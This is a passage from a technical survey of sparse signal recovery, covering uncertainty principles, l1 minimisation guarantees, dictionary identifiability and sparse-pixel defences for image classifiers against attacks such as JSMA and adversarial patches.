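| x₂ | −½ | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |
| δ₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x' (both pairs) | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | −½ | ½ | −½ | ½ |

If we measure brightness from mid-grey, ½ is white and −½ is black. In the first pair the attacker turned two white pixels black, and in the second, two black pixels white. Both clean signals use two frequencies, both perturbations change two pixels, and every value is a valid brightness, so the assumptions give us no reason to prefer either pair.

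The limit is exact for n = 16. A comb with ones only at positions 0 and 8 has two nonzero pixels and eight nonzero frequencies, so it gives rival pairs for k = 4 and t = 1. Swapping the roles of pixels and frequencies gives rival pairs for k = 1 and t = 4. Every other combination with kt ≥ 4 allows at least as many nonzero frequencies and pixels as one of these two cases or k = t = 2, so it has rival pairs too.

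The factor 4 comes from not knowing which frequencies and pixels are involved. If the defender knew both, kt < n would be enough. Even that condition can be stricter than necessary, because uniqueness depends on which positions are nonzero as well as how many. Suppose the attacker can change only the eight even positions of a 16-entry signal, and the clean signal uses eight neighbouring frequencies. Then kt = 64, far above n = 16, but the split is still unique. Riegler and Bölcskei's results imply that a nonzero signal with those frequencies has at most √(8/16), or about 71%, of its ℓ2 length on the even positions, so it can't lie entirely on them. The four-tooth comb makes the split ambiguous because its pixels and its frequencies are both evenly spaced.

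For real images the guarantees are modest. The discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression uses, is a common choice because photographs are approximately sparse in it. Bafna and colleagues note that its entries are also of order 1/√n. For a 28 by 28 digit image the largest entry is 1/14, so the product inequality guarantees uniqueness when 4kt < 196, or kt < 49. If the attacker changes ten pixels, the guarantee applies only if at most four cosine coefficients describe the clean digit exactly. Most images with more coefficients may still have a unique split, but this argument doesn't prove it. Real images also have many small nonzero coefficients, so Bafna and colleagues add a third term to the sum for what the sparse part leaves out.

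### Signals of prime length

The combs exist because 16 has divisors. If n is a prime number p, no evenly spaced comb fits, and Tao, in *An uncertainty principle for cyclic groups of prime order*, proves a much stronger inequality. For any nonzero signal of prime length,

(nonzero pixels) + (nonzero frequencies) ≥ p + 1

The proof uses a theorem that Chebotarev proved in 1926. It states that any square submatrix of a Fourier matrix of prime size *p* is invertible. Suppose a signal has *a* nonzero pixels and *b* nonzero frequencies, with *a* + *b* ≤ *p*. Then at least *a* of its frequencies are zero, and choosing *a* of them gives *a* equations for the *a* unknown pixel values. By Chebotarev's theorem, the only solution is zero, so the signal is zero.

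The pair is therefore unique whenever 2k + 2t ≤ p. For n = 17 this allows k = t = 4, but for n = 16 uniqueness fails even at k = t = 2. No basis can do better, because the dimension count in the previous section requires 2k + 2t ≤ n. Tao also proves the converse, that any two nonempty sets of pixels and frequencies with at least p + 1 members in total are the exact supports of some signal. For n = 17, uniqueness therefore fails once k + t reaches 9.

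This is much less useful in practice than it looks, because a unique split can be very sensitive to noise. Take n = 17 and let d have the entries 1, 7, 21, 35, 35, 21, 7 and 1 in eight neighbouring positions and zeros elsewhere. Tao's result implies that d has at least ten nonzero frequencies, but the seven lowest (0, ±1, ±2 and ±3) account for 99% of its squared length. Let y be the part of d with those seven frequencies. We can write y as the difference of two clean signals with at most four frequencies each, and d as the difference of two perturbations with four pixels each. The two attacked inputs then differ by only 9% of d's length, while the clean signals differ by almost all of it. The constant C from the previous section, which bounds how much an error in x' can grow in x, is therefore more than 10. If k and t stay near n/4, the same construction makes C grow exponentially with n.

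The result also fails for square images with a prime side length. In a 17 by 17 image, a vertical line one pixel wide has 17 nonzero pixels, and its two-dimensional Fourier transform has 17 nonzero frequencies. The product of these two counts is 289, the number of pixels in the image, so the weaker product inequality is again the best possible. Tao describes the general pattern, in which lines and planes take the place of the combs in the n = 16 case.

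### Choosing the basis

All these results require the clean signal and the perturbation to be sparse in different bases. If D were the pixel basis too, the input (1, 0, 0, 0) could be an unperturbed signal with one nonzero pixel or a blank image with one perturbed pixel. The joined matrix would contain every column twice, so the spark would be 2 and μ would be 1.

Uniqueness can fail just as badly when the two bases only partly overlap. Wavelet bases often describe photographs with few coefficients, which keeps k small. But in the simplest of them, the Haar basis, the finest atoms cover only two pixels, for example (1, −1, 0, …, 0)/√2. The input (1, 0, 0, …, 0) could then be a blank image with the first pixel changed, or the clean signal (1, −1, 0, …, 0) with the second pixel changed, so uniqueness fails at k = t = 1 however long the signal is. A good basis must describe clean images with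 few atoms and also spread each atom over many pixels. Fourier and cosine waves spread more widely than wavelets but may need more coefficients for the same image.

The defender must also fix the basis before the attack. Every nonzero vector is 1-sparse in any orthonormal basis that includes that vector scaled to length 1. A defender who chose the basis after seeing x' could therefore make x' itself 1-sparse and conclude that δ = 0. The defender could do the same for x' − δ with any other δ, so assuming only that x is sparse in some basis doesn't rule out any δ.

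A defender can prepare several bases in advance and join their atoms into one dictionary. This may reduce k, but extra columns never raise the spark and may lower it. The basis doesn't have to be secret, because the uniqueness results cover every perturbation of at most t pixels, including one that an attacker designs using knowledge of D.

The choice also determines which attacks the theory covers. A dense attack is not t-sparse in pixels for any useful t, and it may be sparse in the basis that describes the clean signals.

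### Learned dictionaries

A defender can use a Fourier or wavelet basis for D, or learn D from clean training data by looking for atoms that reproduce the data with few coefficients. After training, D is fixed, and the results above apply to it as they do to any other dictionary. But the data may not determine D uniquely. In that case, two training runs may give different signal sets, and each set may give its own unique split of the same attacked input.

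Suppose every training signal is a multiple of (1, 1), and k = 2. A dictionary with the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduces the data perfectly, and so does one whose only atom is (1, 1)/√2. With the first dictionary, any vector in the plane can be a clean signal, so (3, 4) could be clean, but with the second, only multiples of (1, 1) can be clean, so (3, 4) must have been attacked. The training data give no basis for choosing between the dictionaries because the first one's two atoms always appear in the same proportion.

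Reordering a dictionary's atoms or reversing the sign of one doesn't change the signal set, so uniqueness here means uniqueness up to order and sign. *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2019) gives general conditions under which the dictionary with the sparsest descriptions is unique in this sense and changes little under noise. It also shows that some or all of the original atoms can sometimes be recovered even when the spark condition fails.

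*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) studies the same question for sparse autoencoders, a newer way of learning dictionaries. A sparse autoencoder is a small network made up of an encoder, which turns an input into a k-sparse coefficient vector, and a dictionary, which turns those coefficients back into an approximation of the input. Researchers mostly use sparse autoencoders to break down the internal activations of larger networks, but separate training runs on the same data often produce different dictionaries.

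Their first theorem shows that fixing the dictionary doesn't necessarily determine the coefficients. They construct a dictionary with extra atoms in the same plane, like (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) from earlier, so that two encoders can use different atoms and still reproduce every input equally well. This matters for interpreting individual atoms but less for separating an attack, because both encoders return the same x, and the pair (x, δ) depends only on x.

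Their second theorem shows that two independently trained sparse autoencoders nearly agree if both satisfy six assumptions. Here a "pattern" is the set of atoms that the encoder uses for one input.

- For the atoms in any two patterns that occur in the data, taken together, the squared length of Dz is between 1 − r and 1 + r times the squared length of z, for some r below 1. This keeps atoms that might be confused well apart.
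- For every atom, the data contain two patterns that share that atom and no other. For any two atoms, the data also contain two patterns with nothing in common, one including each atom.
- The reconstruction error is below a fixed limit for every input. The limit depends on k, r and how varied the data are.
- For each pattern of k atoms, the coefficients vary in all k directions and fill a region of positive k-dimensional volume, with a probability density that stays above some positive level there.
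- The inputs have bounded length.
- Given its choice of atoms, the encoder uses the coefficients that minimise the squared error.

Under these assumptions, the two dictionaries and their coefficients match except for order and sign, with an error that shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. Nelson and colleagues corrected the fourth assumption after the paper was accepted, when they found that their original version was too weak while translating the proof into Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

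The first assumption replaces the stricter classical conditions, which must hold for every possible pattern. A dictionary as large as the one in the experiments needs some such relaxation. D has 4,096 atoms of length 768, and any dictionary of that size, joined with the pixel basis, has a coherence of at least 0.033. The general coherence bound therefore cannot guarantee uniqueness when k + t is above 15, and k alone is 40 in the experiments.

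The trained models don't meet the third assumption, however. With unit-length inputs and k = 40, the theorem's formula requires an error of at most about 0.007, even in the most favourable case. The lowest average squared error reported on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, is 0.148, which corresponds to an error of about 0.38. The similarity of those dictionaries is therefore an experimental result that the theorem doesn't explain.

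Nelson and colleagues trained several copies of each model from different random starting points and compared them. Similarity is the average absolute cosine between matched atoms. Overlap is the number of atoms that both copies use for an input, divided by the number that at least one of them uses. Both equal 1 when the copies agree perfectly. The synthetic data come from a known random dictionary.

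| Model | Similarity, synthetic | Overlap, synthetic | Similarity, Pythia | Overlap, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sparse autoencoder | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative coefficients allowed | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With all their changes, including a stronger encoder | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data, the full set of changes makes the dictionary almost perfectly reproducible. On real activations, the modified model reconstructs the inputs more accurately than the standard one, but its dictionary is slightly less reproducible. Nelson and colleagues describe the stability on real data as far from perfect and suspect that training fails to find the best solution.

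The first assumption covers only patterns that occur in the training data, and Nelson and colleagues don't claim that their result holds outside that distribution. An attacked input may cause the encoder to choose a combination of atoms that it would never choose for a clean input, so two dictionaries that agree on clean data may still split an attacked input differently.

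## Finding the sparse pair, and how many corrupted entries it tolerates

The limits on k and t in the previous section guarantee that only one pair fits, but they don't show how to find it. Trying every choice of atoms and pixels takes even longer than searching over pixels alone. With four cosine coefficients and ten changed pixels in a 784-pixel image, there are about 3.6 × 10³² choices. Candes and Tao (2004) point out in *Decoding by Linear Programming* that finding the sparsest solution of a system with more unknowns than equations is NP-hard in general. No known method stays fast on all such problems as they grow, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

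### Minimising a sum instead of a count

The standard way around this is to minimise the sum of absolute values instead of the number of nonzero entries:

minimise ‖c‖₁ + ‖δ‖₁ subject to x' = Dc + δ

This can be written as a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. We write each unknown as the difference of two non-negative numbers and minimise the sum of all those numbers. For the 784-pixel image, this gives 3,136 variables and 784 equations.

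The atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) from earlier show why minimising the sum favours sparse answers. The signal (3, 4) can be written with coefficients (3, 4, 0), which sum to 7, or (0, 0, 5), which sum to 5, so the program returns the second, which uses only one atom. Minimising the sum of squares instead gives (1.5, 2, 2.5), which uses all three atoms, because squaring penalises one large coefficient more than several medium ones.

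### The null space property

The program sometimes returns the wrong pair, and a condition on D determines when. If (c, δ) is the true pair, every other solution of the equations has the form (c + h, δ − Dh) for some nonzero h. The vectors (h, −Dh) form the null space of [D I], the set of vectors that this matrix sends to zero.

For a set K of atoms, let h_K be h with all entries outside K replaced by zero, and define (Dh)_T in the same way for a set T of pixels. The null space property holds if

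‖h_K‖₁ + ‖(Dh)_T‖₁ < ½ (‖h‖₁ + ‖Dh‖₁)

for every nonzero h, every set K of at most k atoms and every set T of at most t pixels. In other words, no k atoms and t pixels together carry half of the total size of a null space vector.

The property guarantees that the program finds the true pair. Let K contain the atoms that c uses, and T the pixels that δ changes. Outside K, c is zero, so the new coefficients there have the total size ‖h‖₁ − ‖h_K‖₁. Inside K, the triangle inequality shows that the total is at least ‖c‖₁ − ‖h_K‖₁. Adding the two gives

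‖c + h‖₁ ≥ ‖c‖₁ + ‖h‖₁ − 2‖h_K‖₁

The same argument gives ‖δ − Dh‖₁ ≥ ‖δ‖₁ + ‖Dh‖₁ − 2‖(Dh)_T‖₁. By the null space property, the terms added to ‖c‖₁ + ‖δ‖₁ have a positive sum, so every other solution has a larger total ℓ₁ norm than the true pair.

The converse also holds. If the inequality fails for some h, K and T, let the true pair be c = −h_K and δ = (Dh)_T. Adding h to c and subtracting Dh from δ gives another solution whose objective value is no larger, so the program is not guaranteed to return the true pair.

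Checking the property for a given dictionary is difficult because computing the quantities involved is NP-hard, according to a proof cited by Juditsky, Kılınç Karzan and colleagues (2012) in *Accuracy guaranties for ℓ1 recovery of block-sparse signals*. Coherence is easy to compute and gives a more cautious test. By the argument that linked it to the spark, no entry of a null space vector exceeds μ/(1 + μ) times the vector's ℓ1 norm in magnitude. Fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 entries therefore make up less than half of that norm, so the general coherence bound that guarantees a unique pair also guarantees that the program finds it.

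For two orthonormal bases, the program tolerates almost as large a k + t as the uniqueness bound allows. Candes and Tao report that in the most favourable case it succeeds when k + t is at most 0.914√n, where n is the number of entries in x'. For n = 784, this limits k + t to 25, compared with 27 under the uniqueness bound. But √n is a smaller fraction of n for larger images, and Candes and Tao wanted a method that still works when a fixed fraction of the entries is wrong.

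### A nine-pixel example

Suppose a clean image has nine pixels, all with the same grey level. The dictionary has one atom, with the value ⅓ at every pixel, so a grey level of s has the coefficient 3s. The clean image has grey level ½, and the attacker turns some of its pixels black.

The program then has only one unknown, s. With two black pixels and s between 0 and ½, the coefficient adds 3s to the objective, the seven untouched pixels add 7(½ − s), and the two black pixels add 2s. The total is 3.5 − 2s, which falls until s = ½, and the objective rises for larger s. The program therefore returns the right answer, c = 1.5 with a perturbation of −½ at the two black pixels.

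| Black pixels | Cost for s between 0 and ½ | Grey level returned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 − 2s | ½ (correct) |
| 3 | 3 | any value from 0 to ½ |
| 4 | 2.5 + 2s | 0 |

With four black pixels, the program returns a blank image and treats the five untouched pixels as the attack. The null space property gives the same limit. Here ‖Dh‖₁ is 3|h| and each pixel contributes |h|/3, so the inequality becomes 1 + t/3 < 2, or t < 3.

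The pair is unique for up to four changed pixels, because two different flat images differ in all nine pixels, while two perturbations of at most four pixels each can differ in at most eight. So with three or four black pixels, the program fails to find the pair even though the assumptions determine it.

A different program closes the gap in this case. If we drop ‖c‖₁ and minimise only ‖x' − Dc‖₁, the best s is the median of the nine pixel values, which is correct as long as at least five pixels are untouched. This version, called ℓ1 regression, makes sense when D has far fewer atoms than the image has pixels, because c then does not need to be sparse.

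The median can tolerate many more changed pixels when some become darker and others lighter. If the attacker turns four pixels black and four white, the median is still ½, although only one pixel is untouched. The number of changed pixels therefore matters less than whether they shift the median in the same direction.

### Random errors in photographs of faces

Face recognition was an early application of the joint program, which minimises ‖c‖₁ + ‖δ‖₁. In *Robust Face Recognition via Sparse Representation*, Wright, Yang and colleagues (2009) used it to recognise people under changing light and expression, and when part of the face was covered. The dictionary is the set of training photographs described earlier, and δ represents the corruption in the damaged pixels. After solving the program, the method rebuilds the face from each person's coefficients in turn and chooses the person whose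 reconstruction has the smallest error.

With random pixel damage, this worked far better than the theory of the time could explain. *Dense Error Correction via L1-Minimization* (Wright and Ma, 2008) reports almost perfect recognition of 38 people with up to 60% of the pixels corrupted. Coherence cannot explain this result because photographs of faces are too alike. In one set of 8,064-pixel photographs, scaled to length 1, every photograph has an inner product of at least 0.723 with the normalised average face. The average inner product between two photographs is therefore more than 0.5, so the general coherence bound allows only one nonzero entry in c and δ together.

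Wright and Ma explain the results with a model in which the atoms form a tight cluster. Each atom is a common vector b of length 1 plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν/√n in each entry, where ν is small. No entry of b is larger than a constant times 1/√n, so b spreads over many pixels. The model also makes the following assumptions.

- The number of atoms grows in proportion to n.
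- The coefficients are non-negative, and the number of nonzero ones grows more slowly than n, at most like n^(1−η) for some η > 0.
- The errors fall on a random set of pixels, with every set of the given size equally likely.
- Each error is positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the others. Its size can be anything.

Their theorem states that if the cluster is tight enough, the joint program can correct any fixed fraction of errors below 100%. With probability approaching 1 as n grows, a random choice of dictionary, error positions and signs allows exact recovery of every clean signal that fits the model.

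The random signs are crucial. If the true coefficients change by a small amount h, the objective rises by |(Dh)ᵢ| at each untouched pixel, and rises or falls by that amount at each corrupted pixel, depending on the sign of the error. The null space property covers the worst case, in which the objective falls at every corrupted pixel. Suppose Dh has the value a at each of 1,000 pixels, and 600 of them are corrupted. In the worst case, the objective falls by 600a at the corrupted pixels and rises by only 400a at the rest, so minimizing it may give the wrong answer. With random signs, the changes at the 600 corrupted pixels mostly cancel, typically leaving about 24a, which is far less than the 400a rise at the others.

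The result also depends on the other assumptions. Recovering k coefficients generally requires at least k untouched pixels, so k cannot stay proportional to n as the fraction of errors approaches 100%. Wright and Ma also warn that the program generally fails in such a tight cluster when the coefficients can have either sign.

Their simulations agree with the theorem. With 500 pixels, 125 atoms and 15 nonzero coefficients, the program still usually succeeded with more than 60% of the entries corrupted. A greedy method that selects atoms in stages broke down at around 40%, as did Candes and Tao's approach of first multiplying x' by a matrix that sends every atom to zero. When Wright and Ma increased the number of pixels from 100 to 1,600, the program corrected a growing fraction of errors.

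Wright and Ma found the same trend with real photographs as atoms, from 34 by 30 pixels with 4 people up to 96 by 84 pixels with 38 people. The test images were artificial mixtures of seven training photographs of one person, so that they could check the coefficients. Before corruption, these images fitted the dictionary exactly, unlike new photographs. The simulated errors also had random positions and signs. Sunglasses would break both assumptions because they darken a group of neighbouring pixels.

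### Errors chosen by an adversary

An attacker who sees the image can choose which pixels to change and in which direction. Wright and Ma's theorem covers almost all combinations of positions and signs, but the attacker could choose one of the exceptions, so a guarantee against attacks must cover every δ with at most t nonzero entries.

No method can give such a guarantee when t is half of n or more. Candes and Tao show this by building an input that copies half of its entries from one clean signal and half from another. Either signal could be the original, with half of its entries changed.

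They then prove a positive result for ℓ1 regression when D is a Gaussian dictionary, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution, with fewer atoms than x' has entries. The vector c need not be sparse. In the limit of large n, the method recovers x for every perturbation that changes at most 0.023% of the entries when n is twice the number of atoms, or 0.036% when n is four times the number. For a colour image with 150,528 entries, 0.023% is about 34 entries. In their experiments, the method worked with about 17% and 34% of entries corrupted, and they call their proved limits overly pessimistic.

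*The Price of Privacy and the Limits of LP Decoding* (Dwork, McSherry and Talwar, 2007) shows that ℓ1 regression with a Gaussian dictionary corrects every perturbation that changes less than about 23.9% of the entries, provided n is a large enough multiple of the number of atoms. Above that fraction, an adversary can make it fail. The paper studies how much of a private database someone can reconstruct from partly false answers, which is the same mathematical problem.

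The number comes from the null space property without its coefficient terms, which requires that no t entries of Dh make up half of its ℓ1 norm. With a Gaussian dictionary, the entries of Dh look like draws from a normal distribution. Entries more than τ standard deviations from zero account for a share e^(−τ²/2) of the total absolute value. This share is one half at τ = √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, and 23.9% of the entries lie farther than that from zero.

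Karmalkar and Price (2018), in *Compressed Sensing with Adversarial Sparse Noise via L1 Regression*, describe a simple attack that reaches this limit. The attacker sets the entries of x with the largest absolute values to zero until more than half of its ℓ1 norm is gone. The blank signal then fits x' better than x does, as in the nine-pixel example.

Dwork and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which recovery succeeded above the 23.9% limit, with nearly 30% corruption when n was twice the number of atoms and 35% when it was four times. They think the likely reason is that the errors in those experiments did not depend on the dictionary or the signal. A count of dimensions supports this explanation. With N Gaussian atoms, a nonzero Dh has at most N − 1 zero entries, so the pair is always unique only if 2t ≤ n − N. For n = 2N this means at most 25% corruption, so at nearly 30% no method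 can recover the pair for every perturbation.

Karmalkar and Price extend the 23.9% limit to sparse signals. They minimise ‖x' − Dc‖₁ subject to ‖c‖₁ ≤ λ, where λ is at least the true ‖c‖₁. If c has k nonzero coefficients out of N, x' needs only a constant multiple of k log(N/k) entries, so D can have more atoms than x' has entries. The error bound grows with the amount by which λ exceeds the true norm, so the defender needs to choose λ close to that norm.

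The known guarantees for the joint program are weaker. Karmalkar and Price report that an early analysis, which weighted both terms equally, allowed an error fraction of about 1/log N. Li later proved that a different weight on ‖δ‖₁ allows a constant fraction, but following the proof directly gives a value below 1%. Karmalkar and Price suspect that the joint program's true limit is not close to 23.9%, but they don't prove it.

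The table keeps the settings apart. "Any" means that the result covers errors chosen by an adversary who knows D and x.

| Dictionary and coefficients | Program | Errors | Fraction corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, n = 2N, any c (Candes and Tao) | ℓ1 regression | Any | 0.023% proved |
| Gaussian, n = 2N, any c (Candes and Tao) | ℓ1 regression | Not adapted to D and x | About 17% in experiments |
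| Gaussian, n a large multiple of N, any c (Dwork and colleagues) | ℓ1 regression | Any | 23.9%, exact limit |
| Gaussian, sparse c (Karmalkar and Price) | ℓ1 regression with ‖c‖₁ ≤ λ | Any | 23.9%, exact limit |
| Gaussian, sparse c (Li's proof) | Joint program, weighted | Any | Below 1% proved |
| Tight cluster, very sparse non-negative c (Wright and Ma) | Joint program | Random positions and signs | Approaches 100% as n grows |

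When n is much larger than N, the pair is unique for almost any corrupted fraction below one half, so the gap between 23.9% and one half comes from the algorithms. Classical statistical methods can find the pair, but all known ones take time exponential in the number of unknowns. Minimising the sum of |x' − Dc|^p over the entries, with p below 1, also moves the limit towards one half as p shrinks, but this problem appears to be NP-hard in general. Karmalkar and Price leave open whether any fast algorithm can handle every fraction below one half.

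These percentages don't apply directly to photographs, because image dictionaries aren't Gaussian. Dwork and colleagues show that the limit for exact recovery is lower even for dictionaries with random entries of +1 and −1, although with up to 23.9% corruption the method still recovers all but a constant number of the coefficients. The limit depends on how evenly Dh spreads over the pixels. In the nine-pixel example, Dh spreads perfectly evenly, and ℓ1 regression tolerates four changes out of nine. If one atom covers only a single pixel, an attacker can imitate that atom by changing the pixel, so the method tolerates no changes.

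Both papers also allow a small error in every entry. Dwork and colleagues prove that if the attacker arbitrarily changes fewer than 23.9% of the entries and every other entry is off by at most α, the error in the recovered coefficients is at most a constant times α. This property, called stable recovery, limits the error caused by rounding and mild sensor noise.

### Phase transitions

In one of Wright and Ma's simulations, the number of nonzero coefficients was always 5% of the number of pixels. The success rate fell sharply when about 60% of the pixels were corrupted, and the drop became steeper as n grew. This kind of abrupt change from almost certain success to almost certain failure is called a phase transition. *Sharp recovery bounds for convex demixing, with applications* (McCoy and Tropp, 2012) and *Corrupted Sensing* (Foygel and Mackey, 2013) study phase transitions for general sums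 of two structured signals.

In the simplest case, D is a random orthonormal basis drawn independently of c and δ. The program minimises ‖c‖₁ while keeping ‖δ‖₁ no larger than its true value. Both c and δ have an effective dimension, which is larger than the number of nonzero entries because the positions of those entries are unknown. For large n, the program almost always succeeds if the sum of the two effective dimensions is less than n, and almost always fails if it is greater. This resembles the earlier rule for two known subspaces, whose dimensions must add up to at most n.

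If a fraction ρ of the entries is nonzero, the effective dimension divided by n is the smallest value, over all τ ≥ 0, of

ρ(1 + τ²) + (1 − ρ) E[max(|g| − τ, 0)²]

where g is a standard normal variable and E denotes the average. This gives 0.20 for ρ = 5%, 0.50 for ρ = 19.3% and 0.79 for ρ = 45%. With 1,000 pixels, the program can therefore separate about 190 nonzero coefficients from 190 changed pixels, or 50 coefficients from 450 changed pixels.

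These numbers are far above the guarantees that cover every pair. For 1,000 pixels and the Fourier basis, the rule 4kt < n allows only 15 coefficients and 15 changed pixels. The phase transition describes a typical pair, whose perturbation is unrelated to the basis, so Karmalkar and Price class Foygel and Mackey's work with research on non-adversarial corruption. The calculation no longer applies if an attacker who knows D chooses δ to suit it. Photographs are also not even approximately sparse in a random basis.

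## Sparse pixel attacks on image classifiers

Small images are nearly sparse in a cosine basis, and some attacks change only a few pixels, so the two-basis theory fits this case better than any other. Bafna and colleagues built a defence on this theory. They argue that such attacks are also the realistic ones, because a sticker on a road sign or patterned glasses on a face greatly change part of an image and leave the rest unchanged.

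### The algorithm

The defender first chooses k, the number of cosine coefficients to keep, and t, a limit on the number of changed pixels. The algorithm, iterative hard thresholding, maintains one estimate of the clean image and one of the perturbation. Both start at zero, and each round updates both from the previous round's values:

1. Subtract the estimated perturbation from x', compute the cosine coefficients of the result, and keep only the k largest in absolute value. These give the new clean image.
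2. Subtract the previous estimate of the clean image from x' and keep only the t largest entries in absolute value. These give the new perturbation.

For example, the flat nine-pixel image from the previous section has grey level ½, the attacker turns one pixel black, and k = t = 1. The largest coefficient always belongs to the constant atom here, so the first update averages the nine pixels.

| Round | Estimated grey level | Estimated perturbation |
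|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.5 at one of the grey pixels |
| 2 | 0.389 | −0.444 at the black pixel |
| 3 | 0.494 | −0.389 at the black pixel |
| 4 | 0.488 | −0.494 at the black pixel |
| 5 | 0.499 | −0.488 at the black pixel |

In the first round, the algorithm picks the wrong pixel because the estimated clean image is still blank. It picks the right pixel from the second round on, and the error in the grey level shrinks by a factor of nine every two rounds.

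Ordinary compression, which only keeps the largest coefficients of x', would stop at 0.444. Its error also grows with the size of the change, since one extreme pixel affects every coefficient. In this example, the iterative method converges to ½ regardless of the value the attacker gives the pixel.

### The tail term

Real images are only approximately sparse. The head of an image is the part described by its k largest coefficients, and the tail is the rest, with ℓ2 norm r.

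Exact recovery is impossible if clean images can have tails. Suppose these tails can have length up to 1, and one pixel is 0.5 brighter than the head predicts. The extra 0.5 could come from the attacker or from the clean image. Any guarantee must therefore allow an error that depends on r.

Bafna and colleagues prove theirs in two steps. After enough rounds, the combined error in the head's coefficients and the perturbation is at most about 4r. The second step improves the bound for the head. The true and estimated perturbations each change at most t pixels, so the error in the perturbation covers at most 2t. Each cosine atom has entries of order 1/√n, so this error shifts any single coefficient by at most a constant times r√(t/n). For k coefficients together, this gives

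‖estimated head − true head‖₂ ≤ C r √(kt/n)

for some constant C. With k = 40, t = 10 and n = 784, the square root is 0.71, so the bound is not much smaller than the tail unless C is small.

The theorem needs t to be at most a small constant times n/k. *Recovery Guarantees for Compressible Signals with Adversarial Noise* (Dhaliwal and Hambrook, 2019) points out that the theorem's statement omits this condition, although the proof uses it. The improved bound also needs a clear gap between the kth largest coefficient and the next, a requirement missing from the proof. If k = 1 and the two largest coefficients are 1 and 0.99, an error of 0.01 in each can reverse their order. The algorithm then keeps the wrong coefficient, and the resulting error is about 1.4 however large n is. The weaker bound of 4r still holds here because the tail has length at least 0.99.

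The algorithm returns only the head, so the classifier has to work without the tail. Bafna and colleagues therefore trained the classifier on compressed images, which lowered accuracy by less than 1% on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and by less than 2.5% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures of the same size.

### Results against attacks that ignore the defence

The experiments used k = 40 for digits and k = 35 for clothing. One attack, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), uses gradients to choose up to a fixed number of pixels to change. The other, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ0 attack, looks for the smallest set of pixels that changes the label. For the ℓ0 attack, the defender was told how many pixels had been changed in each image, but not which ones. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

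| Changed pixels | Digits, attacked | Digits, corrected | Clothing, attacked | Clothing, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 98.7 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| 10 (JSMA) | 83.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 | 86.9 |
| 20 (JSMA) | 57.5 | 90.8 | 41.6 | 85.3 |
| 30 (JSMA) | 41.0 | 86.1 | 24.8 | 83.1 |
| 55 (JSMA) | 31.1 | 77.7 | 16.5 | 80.2 |
| As many as needed (Carlini and Wagner) | 0.0 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 85.7 |

Correction restores most of the lost accuracy. But JSMA is a fairly weak attack that leaves 31% of digits correctly labelled even after changing 55 pixels. Carlini and Wagner's attack lowers the corrected accuracy on digits further than JSMA does with 55 pixels, even though the attacker doesn't know about the defence.

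Bafna and colleagues also tested an adversarial patch, a printed disc that makes classifiers label an image as a toaster. In a 224 by 224 photograph, the patch needs a diameter of about 80 pixels. It then covers some 5,000 pixels, or 10% of the image, which is far more than their algorithm can tolerate. Because the changed pixels are all together, a modified algorithm can try every position of a square block, assume that the perturbation lies inside it, and keep the position that leaves the sparsest image. A block 80 pixels wide has only 21,025 possible positions.

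On 700 ImageNet photographs, the patch reduced accuracy from 76.4% to 12.0%, and correction raised it to 59.7%. Correction also reduced the share of images labelled "toaster" from 85.7% to 4.7%. Knowing the shape of the perturbation can therefore partly make up for its size, although this version of the method has no recovery guarantee.

### Choosing a recovery method when the attack is unknown

A defender may not know whether an attack will be sparse. *Compressive Sensing Based Adaptive Defence Against Adversarial Images* (Gupta, Chattopadhyay and Yadav, 2021) presents four recovery methods and a rule for choosing between them. One method is CoSaMP, a greedy algorithm that repeatedly selects the largest coefficients and refits them. The other three find the coefficients with the smallest ℓ1 norm whose image lies within a set ℓ2 distance of the attacked image x', and they differ only in that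 distance. For digits, it is 0.3 for ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, about 1.1 for ℓ∞ attacks and 2.25 for ℓ0 attacks.

The rule comes from research on problems in which a gambler must learn which of several slot machines pays best. In each round the algorithm picks a method at random, runs it, and examines the residual, which is x' minus the reconstructed image. If the residual resembles the type of attack the method is meant for, the method's score rises, which makes the algorithm more likely to pick it again. For example, the ℓ0 method's score rises when the residual is large overall but has fewer than 15 entries above 0.5. The algorithm takes its answer from the method with the highest score at the end, or from CoSaMP if no score is positive.

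Bafna and colleagues assume that the attacker changes a few pixels. For the ℓ0 method, Gupta and colleagues instead assume that the attacker changes a few Fourier coefficients, because they want to cover perturbations at low as well as high frequencies. The clean signal and the perturbation are then sparse in the same basis, so the split is not unique even when each part has only one nonzero coefficient. An attacked input consisting of a single wave could be a clean image of that wave, or a blank image to which the attacker added it.

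Their theorem for this case is consistent with that ambiguity. If the attacker changes at most τ coefficients, each by at most η, the theorem bounds the recovery error by a constant times τη, plus a term for the tail. But returning x' unchanged already gives an error of at most √τ η, so the theorem doesn't show that the method removes any of the perturbation.

The experiments use JSMA, an attack that changes pixels, so they test something else. The selection rule also counts pixels. With 20 changed pixels, the defence raised accuracy on digits from 0% to 94.9%. With 35 changed pixels on CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 12.4% to 71.6%, on only 250 images.

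Their comparison with earlier defences is unreliable. The 90.8% they list for Bafna and colleagues comes from a test in which JSMA had reduced accuracy only to 57.5%, not to 0%. The 55.9% they list for Dhaliwal and Hambrook matches that paper's result for one recovery algorithm against Carlini and Wagner's attack. Dhaliwal and Hambrook's better algorithm reached 90.1% against JSMA.

### An attack designed for the defence

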